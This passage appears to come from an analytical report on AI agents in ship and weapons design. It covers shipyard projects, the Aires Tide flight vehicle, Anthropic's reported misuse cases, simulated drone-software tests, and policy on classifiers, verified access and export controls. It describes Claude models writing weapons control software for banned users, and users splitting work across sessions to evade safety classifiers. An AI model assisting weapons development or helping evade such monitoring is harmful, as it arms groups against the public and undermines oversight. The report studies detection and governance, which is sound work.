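Neither announcement describes an agent designing part of a ship. The shared data may be the most useful feature for a future chain of agents. MarineLink's *KSOE and Siemens Partner on AI-Powered Shipyard* (2026) reports that yards will be able to send design changes directly to the production floor and suppliers. If that works, errors like the outdated beam will be easier to prevent, whether people or agents make the changes.

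A smaller HD Hyundai project has already produced design tools. Its Samho shipyard and the Korean Register, which certifies ships, spent a year developing an AI model to help decide the number and position of hull supports. Engineers used to repeat a structural analysis for each arrangement, but the model can approximate the result almost immediately, according to MarineLink's *KR, HD Hyundai Samho Complete AI-Powered Design, Analysis Project* (2026). The partners also built a language model service that searches design documents on the yard's own computers, for security. Both are believable uses of AI, but the article gives no accuracy figures for either.

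Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder, announced a broader programme in November with the postal company Poste Italiane and the telecoms company TIM. The programme is meant to automate design and production, and to give workers and robots daily instructions from models that include the construction schedule. MarineLink's *Physical AI in Shipbuilding* (2026) lists these aims but no results. China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026) reported in July that China State Shipbuilding Corporation is also exploring automated design.

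Welding robots could make ships cheaper without changing who designs them. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries uses about 260 robots in production and expects to have nearly 3,000 by 2030, according to Choi (최, 2026), in the Korean article *HD현대중공업 "내년 상반기 '피지컬AI' 기반 로봇 모델 현장 적용"*. The company estimates that it has automated about 75% of the work of making hull sections indoors, but only about 15% of the welding outdoors, where sections vary more and the steel can deform. New robots that adjust their own welding settings should arrive in the first half of 2027.

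The launch of a crewless ship is not evidence of automated design, because an ordinary design office may have designed the ship. In November, HD Hyundai and the US defence company Anduril launched a 600-ton crewless vessel for reconnaissance and surveillance. The Korea Times' *HD Hyundai launches autonomous vessel developed with Anduril* (2026) describes the software that will navigate it and the plan to enter the US Navy's market for such ships.

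### Approval by a classification society

A classification society is an organisation that publishes technical rules for ships, checks designs and construction against them, and certifies the ships that comply. It also inspects ships in service. Insurers and the countries where ships are registered rely heavily on these certificates. According to Bagazinski and colleagues, rules set by members of the International Association of Classification Societies cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

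The societies have started using AI themselves, mostly to find information. In September 2026, ABS launched a chat tool that searches its rules and legal requirements, as MarineLink's *AI and Robotics in Focus at ABS Innovation Summit* (2026) reports. A design agent could use a similar tool to find the rules its design has to meet.

The Japanese classification society ClassNK has an AI assistant that answers questions about inspecting ships in service but does not approve designs. MarineLink's *ClassNK Launches Survey Compass AI Assistant for Ship Management* (2026) reports that the assistant links its answers to the source documents. A design agent should do the same whenever it cites a rule. MarineLink's *ClassNK CEO Hayato Suga Sees Class Evolving with AI* (2026) reports that Suga, ClassNK's president, expects classification societies to move beyond certification and give faster technical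 advice.

An automated design would presumably have to meet the same rules as any other. The gaps in GenISys and MiDShip indicate what evidence a classification society would still need.

| Question | What the research systems provide | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Are the plates and stiffeners strong enough? | MiDShip's 25 checks | Buckling, fatigue and many other rules |
| Can the whole hull withstand bending? | GenISys's estimate for departure with a full cargo, with standard wave loads | Detailed stress calculations along the full length of the ship |
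| Will the ship stay upright? | GenISys's rough estimates, which don't count towards its 187 checks | Corrections for liquid moving in tanks, and a full assessment of flooding after damage |
| Can a yard build it? | Simplified 3D models and drawings | Connections, openings and local reinforcement |

The society would also need the project's records to trace each number to its source, and it should repeat the critical calculations with its own software. Samho and the Korean Register's joint work isn't a problem in itself, but the Register shouldn't rely on the new model alone to check designs that the yard produced with it, because both could miss a mistake in the model.

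Agents may also design closer to the limits in the rules than human designers do. An experienced naval architect often leaves extra margin for problems that no rule mentions, but an agent told to minimise steel has every reason to remove that margin and stop just inside each limit. A classification society that receives such a design should look most closely at the places where many limits are nearly reached at once, and ask for a detailed simulation of those places before anyone cuts steel.

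## Weapons design in state programmes, misuse cases and tests

Much weapons work is secret, unlike ship designs, which a classification society can check from outside. The public evidence comes mainly from organisations describing their own projects, and from an AI company describing what some of its users tried to do. In these accounts, AI speeds up the simulation, software and paperwork behind weapons, but none describes a chain of agents taking a weapon from a brief to a working device.

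### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a US flight test vehicle, a cone 11 feet (3.4 m) tall, designed to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratories developed it with a production site in Kansas City.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced the vehicle in June 2026. NNSA (2026) presented it as the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative that links the national laboratories' supercomputers and equips them with AI. Work on the project began in October 2025, before President Trump launched the mission on 24 November.

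According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026), researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, between October 2025 and March 2026. This work normally takes about two years. They used AI to design the vehicles' internal shape and structure, including where to put parts such as sensors, and to help the vehicles withstand heat and stress. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists the laboratory's contribution as "AI-enabled payload optimization" along with modelling and simulation.

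Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, described the procedure in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. His team connected the AI to the team's simulation software. If an engineer wanted a structure that would hold the payload in place without heating up, the AI ran simulations, compared the results and presented several options. Turner said this freed engineers from spending "99%" of their time setting up such studies, though he seems to have meant the figure loosely.

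The official accounts describe tools used by engineers and do not mention one agent passing its work to another, although an AI that starts simulations and reads the results may well count as an agent. Livermore lists its agent projects separately, and the same three laboratories tried out their multi-agent system, MADA, on fusion research. For Aires Tide, people at the different sites also had to make the handovers, which were difficult. Turner named the "digital thread", getting every laboratory to share design files and resources, as one of the main challenges, ahead of the mechanical engineering.

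The AI was a commercial model. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, says in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the laboratories ran it on classified computers cut off from outside networks, with guardrails configured for national security work. SIGNAL Media calls the model "OpenAI Version 3". This is probably o3, because Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series on Venado, one of the supercomputers used for the design. If so, the project used a model that is now old, and a newer one might contribute more.

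### What the test flights and speed figures cover

Sandia Lab News describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production. The full-size vehicle went on display in Washington, and only smaller versions have flown. In May 2026, the team dropped two of these from a balloon at 32,000 feet (almost 10 km) over a test range in Utah and recovered one. NNSA calls both flights successful, but in its announcement it refers only to "the vehicle" being dropped and doesn't mention the reduced size.

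The drops tested whether the vehicle falls stably and whether its sensors record shock and vibration. They provided little evidence of how it would handle the heat it is supposed to measure, because an object dropped from a balloon falls far more slowly than a warhead returning from space.

The official speed figures don't quite agree either. Cutting 24 months to five is a 4.8-fold speedup, while NNSA says the vehicle was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". The two comparisons may cover different things. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, applied the 15-fold saving to producing the vehicles, which now takes weeks. The saving would then exclude design costs. The five months also end before the drops in May. If the usual two years include test flights, the fair comparison is about seven months, a 3.4-fold speedup, which would still be very fast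 for a government project.

Williams wants the US to be able to use the method to field "bespoke nuclear weapons" quickly, and argues that this ability would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own. He separates designing weapons, where he thinks AI can help, from the decision to use them, which belongs to the President alone.

That separation addresses the fear that an AI might launch a weapon, but not the fear that faster design will speed up an arms race. Williams replies that the US is in a "capabilities race", not an arms race, but a rival that sees new American weapons every year might not care about the difference. Aires Tide is also weak evidence that AI can shorten warhead design. Williams himself says that warheads have unforgiving engineering requirements and take years to develop.

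### How much of the speed came from 3D printing

The laboratories also printed the body of Aires Tide instead of making it by conventional methods, so they changed two things at once. They divided the cone into seven pieces that fit inside one another, printed all seven together in less than six days and then assembled them. The team had printed an earlier prototype in January, and it also printed and tested several smaller versions.

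The total of five months isn't enough to determine AI's share. Hypothetically, if printing cut manufacturing and assembly to one month, design would take the other four.

| How the usual 24 months divide | Saved in manufacturing | Saved in design |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months of design, 12 of manufacturing | 11 months | 8 months |
| 6 months of design, 18 of manufacturing | 17 months | 2 months |

AI could have made design three times as fast in the first case, while in the second nearly all of the speedup came from printing. Turner says the laboratories have data for comparing the time and cost with standard manufacturing, but the published accounts don't show how much AI and printing each contributed.

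Even with the data, it would be hard to separate the two completely. A printer can make internal shapes that would be impractical to machine, so a program that searches for better shapes has more to choose from. Fast printing also reduces the time lost to a mistake, so a team that can replace a part within a week can try a design that it would otherwise study for months.

Venom, a jet-powered aircraft from two US start-ups, suggests that rapid development need not be attributed to AI. Defense Daily's *Venom Prototype Flew 71 Days After Design Start* reports that Mach Industries set the requirements and overall architecture. Divergent Technologies designed the wings, fuselage, skins and control surfaces digitally and printed each as a single piece of aluminium. The electronics and engine were derived from existing designs, so the companies didn't have to develop everything from scratch in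 the 71 days before the prototype flew.

Polygon Journal's *U.S. Firms test Venom Autonomous Strike Aircraft* (2026) says the aircraft reached "flight readiness" in 71 days, a slightly weaker claim than having flown, and attributes the speed to digital manufacturing and modular design. Venom is a demonstrator, like Aires Tide. As with crewless ships, the word "autonomous" does not indicate who designed it.

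Drones were being printed quickly before today's AI agents existed. *US Air Force Designs and 3D Prints Drones with AI* describes a printed drone, designed with software from Titan Dynamics, that a small Air Force unit in Qatar flew in March 2024. According to the headline, the drone was designed and printed with AI in under 48 hours. The AI was probably not a language model running the whole design, since GPT-4o, released two months later, still failed most of EngDesign's tasks.

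Printing and the reuse of existing parts can therefore explain large gains without AI, at least for aircraft simpler than Aires Tide. To measure what AI added, the laboratories would have to design a similar vehicle with the same printer and no AI. They have little reason to spend months on that, so AI's contribution may remain unknown.

### Six misuse cases

State laboratories choose their AI models and agree terms with the supplier. Other weapons developers have used commercial models against the supplier's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes six cases involving conventional (non-nuclear) weapons.

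| Location | Purpose | What Claude did | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | A guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes | Wrote, researched and reviewed control software | A test flight apparently failed |
| China | A system to intercept torpedoes | Drafted and criticised a proposal, wrote parts of the software | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Russia | A swarm of attack drones | Wrote the core software | Tests in simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
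| China | Electronic warfare and attacks on air defences | Built planning software | Twelve versions, with targets in Taiwan as the later default scenario |
| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Searched for suppliers, drafted letters and tenders | Purchasing under way, with some final customers unconfirmed |
| China | Intelligence on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Collected public information, drafted briefings | Reports for senior officials |

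Only the first four cases involve designing weapons or their software. The users ran Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Anthropic's more capable Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic banned the accounts in all six cases.

The Russian swarm was meant to select targets, including people, and attack without a human decision. Anthropic judges that a small freelance team was behind it, not a state organisation. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim to have state funding. Eight of the team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

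### The Yemen case

The group in northern Yemen came closest to a chain of agents. It used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies of the model at once. One wrote the control software, another did research, and a third reviewed what the first had written. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating work to a small team.

However, people did the coordinating agent's job, and the arrangement covered only the software. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that agents designed the rocket's body or engine, or planned how to make them.

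Because the reviewer was another instance of the same model, its approval would have been poor evidence that the software worked. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The users came back within hours to find out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic infers that the test failed. That inference is reasonable, but the cause isn't public. The software may have been faulty, or a mechanical part that no code reviewer could have examined may have broken.

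Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but says its view of the whole programme was limited. Its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. By the time of the ban, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so losing the accounts didn't undo all of its progress.

It is also uncertain who these users were. El Deeb (2026) notes in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* that the Houthi movement controls northern Yemen but that Anthropic did not identify the users. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told the Associated Press that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think the movement would rely on open sources for its weapons. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the users' location does not prove who was in charge.

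### The anti-torpedo proposal

The Chinese anti-torpedo case also used roles, but mainly to produce documents: a technical specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages with a slide deck for executives, and a comparison with American systems based on public information. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a defence manufacturer that wanted to sell a system to the Chinese navy.

After each draft, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert and attack the proposal, then used the criticism to improve the next version. This resembles the critic agent in Pang's system. A company normally waits for busy specialists to read such a document, but the user could get criticism whenever a draft was ready.

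The two groups needed different things from the model. The Yemeni users lacked software engineers, or at least chose to do without them, and their result had to work when launched. The other user's proposal only had to persuade its readers, so Claude could make it clearer and more complete without improving the weapon. Anthropic doesn't report whether the navy or the manufacturer accepted the proposal. The user also had Claude write parts of the control software and a plan for testing them.

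Paperwork may matter more than it seems, because Schmidt's argument about "glue people" also applies to weapons programmes, which have many approvals and compliance documents. A state manufacturer with good engineers could gain months by using agents for this work, while a small group that answers to nobody would gain less because it has much less paperwork.

The six cases can't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, can detect misuse only on its own service, and misses users who hide their purpose well enough. The Chinese planning software also connected to a model that its developer ran privately, which no AI company could observe.

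### Tests with simulated drones

Case reports show what people tried, but not how good the models are at it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published alongside the misuse report, tests this directly. One part covers finding people from photographs and posts, and the other tests whether a model working alone can write flight software for a simulated drone.

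The three drone tests were guiding the drone to a vehicle, dropping a payload on a target, and reaching a destination while someone interferes with satellite navigation. The model wrote the software from a written brief. After each simulated launch, it saw the result and could revise its code, much like the agents that redesigned beams and stents. The guidance test had nine settings of different difficulty. Each model made five attempts at every setting, with twelve launches per attempt, for a total of 540 launches per model.

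The table shows the share of successful launches in the guidance test and the share of successful flights in the payload test. All the models are versions of Claude except Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

| Model | Guidance, all nine settings | Guidance, easiest setting | Payload, easiest setting | Payload, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 20% | 80% | Nearly 100% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 13% | 70% | 92% | 4% |
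| Mythos 5 | 10% | 53% | Nearly 100% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 15% | 83% | Almost 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 92% | Almost 0% |

Opus 5's 20% score is an average across one setting it could mostly handle and several that no model could. It also counts all twelve launches, including those the model used to find its mistakes. Software that failed six times and then worked six times would score 50%, even if the final version never failed again. The score therefore depends on how quickly a model reaches a solution as well as how good the solution is, so it doesn't measure the reliability of the finished software.

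Small differences in the table mean little because the 60 launches in each setting come from only five attempts. Launches within one attempt share most of their code, so one good or bad idea can affect a dozen results. The gap between 13% and 10% could easily be luck, but the gap between 20% and 1.6% is too large to be explained that way.

Opus 5 did better than the two Mythos models partly because it tested its software before using a launch on it and changed less code between launches, about 9% compared with 25% for Mythos Preview. Rewriting a quarter of a program after every failure makes it hard to tell which change helped.

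How far Kimi K3 trails Opus 5 depends on the task. Nearly all of Kimi K3's successes in the guidance test came from the easiest setting. In the payload test, it came much closer to Opus 5, succeeding on 53% of flights when the target moved slowly, against 76% for Opus 5. In the navigation test, Kimi K3 flew well when the satellite signal was accurate but failed in every setting with interference. Opus 5 finished close to the destination on about a third of flights when the signal was only blocked. No model succeeded in the hardest setting.

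### Why a good score is not a working weapon

These tests covered one model doing one job. Opus 5 wrote software for a drone that somebody else had designed and that already existed, at least in the simulator, and the brief stated exactly what to do. No other agent depended on the result, so the tests can't show whether a chain of agents would notice a change in the drone's weight or pass an old figure to the next step. A full design would also include the body, power supply and electronics, a way to manufacture them, and evidence that everything works together.

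The simulator also leaves out much of the real world. Anthropic acknowledges that the simulated images are far simpler than a real camera's. This makes the task easier in some ways, because the software encounters fewer unexpected sights, but harder in others, because a simulated vehicle is easier to hide and real drones may carry better cameras. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces hardware testing for equipment that must work on a battlefield.

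Yet Anthropic argues that the scores are "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet access, no library of finished solutions and no person to help them read the flight data. Someone with a real project could have all three, and a human partner could fix many of the weaker models' mistakes.

This is convincing for the software. If Opus 5 can solve a simulated task alone, a competent person working with it should do at least as well on the same task. But it doesn't follow that the scores are a minimum for building weapons. A working weapon needs a reliable drone as well as excellent flight software, and help from the internet won't necessarily be enough to build one.

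As Anthropic itself says, the tests also don't measure uplift, the difference AI makes to what people can do. A model could score 80% on a task its users could already do without it, saving them time but giving them no new ability. A model that scored 15% could still give a stuck team the one idea it needed.

### How much AI adds

The security expert Bruce Schneier concluded from the Yemen case, in *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), that AI systems "democratize expertise and capability", usually for the better but not always. He told readers to expect more such cases. Anthropic similarly reasons that people who can write good guidance software have been scarce and expensive, so a model that writes it makes precise weapons available to more groups.

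Clive Robinson, a reader commenting below Schneier's post, said that guidance based on a mobile phone was a group project for second-year undergraduates. He pointed out that university rocket clubs already build their own control systems and that anyone who wants to learn can find plenty of open-source code. On this view, AI has added little that a motivated person could not get before.

Robinson is right that the basic skills are not secret, but skills that are common at universities can still be hard for a particular group to obtain. Students have teachers, classmates, years to learn and often experienced club supervisors. An isolated group may have none of these, and it can't advertise openly for engineers. Robinson's comparison also fits a small rocket much better than the long-range missiles the Yemeni users hoped to build.

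"Democratize" is also an overstatement. Anthropic says the users in its four weapons-development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. They included a defence researcher, people with links to a university and someone associated with a manufacturer. These cases suggest that AI lets people who already know a good deal do more work with fewer colleagues. None shows a beginner becoming a weapons engineer, though beginners may have tried and given up before they did anything notable enough for the report.

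The value of this help depends on what else limits a project. For example, a small firm that wants a drone to survey farmland might need six months for the software and nine months for the body, motors and flight tests. If two teams work in parallel, an AI that cuts the software to one month doesn't make the drone ready any sooner, because the hardware still takes nine. If the firm already has a good drone but no programmer, the same AI could make the project possible.

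The weapons cases fit this pattern fairly well. The US laboratories had engineers, supercomputers, wind tunnels and a test range, so AI mostly saved their staff time. The Yemeni users had hardware, and Claude did work that would otherwise have required programmers. Claude may have helped them a great deal, but a failed launch doesn't prove that it did.

Materials and manufacture remain a serious limit for large weapons, and Anthropic agrees that they will continue to constrain groups "for now". 3D printing hasn't removed that limit. According to SIGNAL Media, the Aires Tide team found that its industry partners could not print the body at the size and speed it needed, so even a complete design would have been of limited use to most companies. This limit matters less for small drones, because people have already converted consumer drones into weapons. Software may be a larger part of the remaining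 difficulty there, so a capable AI model could matter more.

AI is probably most useful to groups that have hardware and some technical knowledge but too few engineers. It should be less useful to a beginner with no workshop. State programmes fall in between, because they already have specialists but AI can save those specialists a lot of time.

A controlled trial could test this without involving weapons. Researchers could ask comparable student teams to build a survey drone, let half of them use AI, and record separately when the software worked in simulation and when the finished drone flew reliably. The results would favour Robinson's view if the teams with AI wrote the software in a tenth of the time but flew only a week earlier, and Schneier's if many of the teams without AI never flew at all.

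## Controlling design work that can serve civilian or military ends

A drone that surveys farmland and a drone that attacks a vehicle both have to stay on course in the wind, so an engineer who solves that problem for one has largely solved it for the other. Such work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military ends. Governments and companies can't ban the calculations without also banning the design of ships, bridges and medical devices, so they have to find out what a calculation is for.

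### Why a single step rarely shows the purpose

A structural calculation needs a shape, a material and a load. A flow calculation needs a shape and a speed, and a control program needs data on how a vehicle responds to its motors. None of these inputs shows what the finished object will be used for. The aluminium bracket from the earlier example could hold a shop sign or a piece of military equipment of the same weight, and the solver would return the same stress.

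Chains of agents make the purpose even harder to see. A good handover contains only what the next agent needs, so the agent that meshes the bracket receives the faces, loads and cell sizes, while the client's brief stays with the coordinating agent. This is sound engineering, but a specialist agent with firm instructions to refuse weapons work could do that work without receiving any sign that the part was for a weapon.

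People have also worked on weapons without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In other cases, the purpose changes after the design is finished. For example, no check on the designers of consumer drones could have revealed that other people would later arm the drones.

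### Who can see what

Five kinds of organisation could notice or stop weapons work, and each has a different part of the picture.

| Point of control | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests and answers on its own service, logins, payments | An answer, a session or an account | Work on other models or on the user's own computer |
| Maker of engineering software | Who holds a licence and, if the software runs online, the files | Licences and online access | Offline copies and free programs |
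| Owner of design data | Who asks for drawings or data sets | Access to them | Copies that are already public or stolen |
| Manufacturer | The exact shape, material, quantity and customer | An order | What a single part is for, and customers with their own machines |
| State | Licence applications, customs records, intelligence | Exports, companies and, through the courts, people | Work that needs no licence and crosses no border |

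Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI developer may now also notice one while the weapon is still a design. But the developer can only withdraw its own help, so a group like the one in Yemen keeps whatever it has already built.

Engineering software is probably the hardest part to control, because programs such as FreeCAD and OpenSCAD are free and anyone can run them offline. Design data is easier to guard where it is scarce, as in shipbuilding, but thieves can still take it. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group stole a drone vision system's complete software development kit and spent several days working out how the product was built.

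Manufacturers and suppliers see something closer to the finished object, but often only one part of it. In the Russian purchasing case, every request for a quote and every supplier search looked ordinary, and the letters concealed who would receive the goods. Sharing information would help, since the developer might know what was said in the conversation, the workshop might know the shape of the part, and the state might know about the buyer. But it would also expose many honest firms' designs to more people.

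### The base-rate problem

A developer can use a classifier, a program that reads each session and flags those that look like weapons work. Anthropic introduced new classifiers for this purpose in 2026 and expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering can serve civilian or military ends. The rarity of weapons work also makes the task difficult.

Suppose one session in 10,000 is weapons work, and a classifier catches 95% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million sessions, 100 are weapons work, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 other sessions, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

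In general, the share of flags that are right is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f),

where b is the share of sessions that are weapons work, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of honest sessions it flags by mistake.

| Weapons work caught | Honest sessions flagged | Right flags per million sessions | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
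| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Even if a monitor caught every weapons session, nearly all its flags would still fall on honest users. Reducing false alarms would help a lot, but they are hardest to avoid where civilian and military work look the same. For example, no reader could tell whether a session containing only a bracket and a load was civilian or military.

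A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a session is weapons work about 94-fold, from 0.01% to 0.94%. That is enough to justify looking further, but not to justify banning someone. If the developer blocked every flagged session, it would interrupt about 105 honest sessions for each one of weapons work. If people spent five minutes reading each flagged session, they would need 841 hours for every million sessions overall.

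### Reviewing whole accounts

The weapons developers in Anthropic's cases split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Reviewing whole accounts partly solves this problem, because signals that are weak in a single session can be stronger evidence when combined.

Suppose the million sessions come from 10,000 accounts with 100 sessions each, and two of those accounts did all the weapons work, using 50 sessions each. If the false alarms were evenly spread, an ordinary account would get about one flag and each weapons account about 48. Even if splitting the work cut the catch rate from 95% to 20%, each weapons account would still get about ten flags.

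However, false alarms aren't evenly spread. A firm that writes navigation software for survey drones may look suspicious every day. Suppose 100 honest accounts do work like this, and the classifier flags 30% of their sessions. With the original catch rate, a developer that reviews every account with at least ten flags would review about 102 accounts, two of which are doing weapons work. The share of correct suspicions is still just 2%, but a small team can study 102 accounts properly.

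Reviewers can also use information that no single session contains, such as the customer's institution. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a grant application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, and this combination led to a wider investigation. The institution alone proves little, however, since Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

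### Verified access and what it costs

Under verified access, a developer checks who a customer is and what they work on before relaxing any safeguards. If 90 of the 100 honest but suspicious-looking firms in the example passed this check, reviewers would have only 12 accounts left to study, and one in six would be a real case. If the classifier blocks the sessions it flags, the 90 firms would also stop losing 30 of every 100 sessions.

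Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for mechanical or aerospace engineering. Anthropic has concluded that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work. The same argument applies to engineering, but far more people design drones and brackets than study dangerous viruses, so the checks would have to be much cheaper.

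They also could not rely only on what customers say about themselves. The user behind the Chinese anti-torpedo proposal claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Even a verified firm may have a dishonest employee or lose its password, so some monitoring has to continue after verification.

Checks can delay legitimate engineers. A two-person firm with a deadline on Friday can't wait two weeks for approval. Students, hobbyists and independent consultants may find it hard to prove their purpose, while a large manufacturer has staff for such paperwork. A badly run scheme could therefore keep newcomers out of drone design without doing much to prevent weapons design.

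Reviewing accounts also reduces customers' privacy, because reviewers need stored records. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this requirement has "real costs for us with customers" and that many users found the model's safeguards too broad. A design session may reveal an unreleased product, and a shipyard that hides its structural drawings from competitors won't want a stranger to read them.

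Deleting all records immediately is also risky. According to Anthropic, the operators of an unauthorised platform for life scientists concealed their users' requests by using a service that kept no data. A reasonable compromise is to keep records for a short, fixed time, let reviewers open them only when an account has collected enough flags, and log who opened them.

### What developers forbid and what they offer governments

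Anthropic forbids ordinary customers from using Claude to develop, design or test weapons, write targeting software, arm drones or get around export controls. The ban covers activities rather than whole industries, so a missile manufacturer could still use Claude to schedule its canteen staff.

Anthropic may adapt its usage restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards to be adequate. In 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a permitted use but still prohibited the design and use of weapons. The company later took a broader position in a dispute with the US Department of War, saying it supported all lawful uses for national security except fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. That wording would allow other lawful weapons design for the US government.

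Other developers have moved towards government work. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its public rules, but still told customers not to develop weapons. The laboratories behind Aires Tide later used an OpenAI model, according to SIGNAL Media. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide whether a model may help with a weapon largely based on who is asking. This is defensible, since states may lawfully arm themselves, but it makes checking users' identities more important than the wording of the ban. It also leaves private companies to decide which governments to trust.

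### Export controls on design information

Export controls restrict the transfer of weapons-related goods, software and knowledge to other countries or to foreigners. They generally don't stop people from creating a design within their own country, although other national laws, such as those on firearms or explosives, may.

Much of the content of these controls comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws. The Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) covers the technology "required" for developing listed weapons and military equipment. "Development" includes every stage before mass production, from design concepts and layouts to testing prototypes. "Required" covers only the knowledge "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled performance or function. Such knowledge remains controlled even if it is also useful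 for a civilian product, unless it is in the public domain or counts as basic scientific research.

For software, the list covers programs specially designed or modified to develop listed equipment, and military programs for simulating weapon systems. An ordinary stress solver doesn't meet that description, though a separate dual-use list may cover some civilian software. Individual countries write similar entries into law. The *UK Military List* (2025), for example, covers goods, software and technology.

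One of the two main sets of US rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covers military items. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines the controlled information as what is required to design, make, test or repair these items, including drawings and plans. It excludes general engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. Under the definition printed by GovInfo (2014), helping a foreigner design a military item is also a controlled "defense service", even inside the United States. That definition refers to furnishing assistance and predates design agents, so it is unclear how it applies when a company's agent gives the help without an engineer knowing.

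The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods and some military ones. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts most technology and software that anyone can obtain freely, such as from a library or a public website. However, a file for making a firearm or its frame remains controlled if someone posts it online in a form that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly. This exception depends on how close the file is to a finished object, so it may be a useful model for controlling agents that turn a description into machine instructions.

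Under these definitions, anyone may use the sag formula for the bookshelf, but a drawing of a bracket for a listed weapon may need a licence before a foreign colleague can open it. This is a problem for a chain because controlled and uncontrolled files may look the same. A firm that handles both should write the export status on the requirement sheet and have every handover repeat it, so that an ordinary program can stop a controlled file from reaching a foreign supplier or an outside model.

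### The US government cuts off a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls directly to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos AI models. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The reported concern was that users could get round the safeguards to find and exploit software flaws, so the case was about hacking rather than weapons design. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

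The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this was legally new. The department appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It also treated remote use as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of online software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give it explicit power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

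On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

The state can therefore stop a commercial model within hours, but in this case doing so also cut off every honest user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that firms may have to find every agent and internal tool that calls a restricted model, directly or indirectly. A shipyard halfway through a design would also have to check that a replacement model doesn't change the results.

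A rule from November 2026 restricts computing power instead. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to use these chips if they provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule could slow the training of large models but would do much less to hinder small design chains, since some useful agents, such as Han and colleagues' motor-design agent, run on an ordinary computer.

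### Rules on designing weapons and rules on using them

The rules on design are separate from those on use. Many public debates about military AI concern its use, for example whether a machine may choose whom to attack.

| Rule | What it governs | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' policies | Design and use with the developer's model | Customers |
| Export controls | Passing on goods, software and design information | Companies and individuals |
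| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Legal review of new weapons | States that have joined the treaty |
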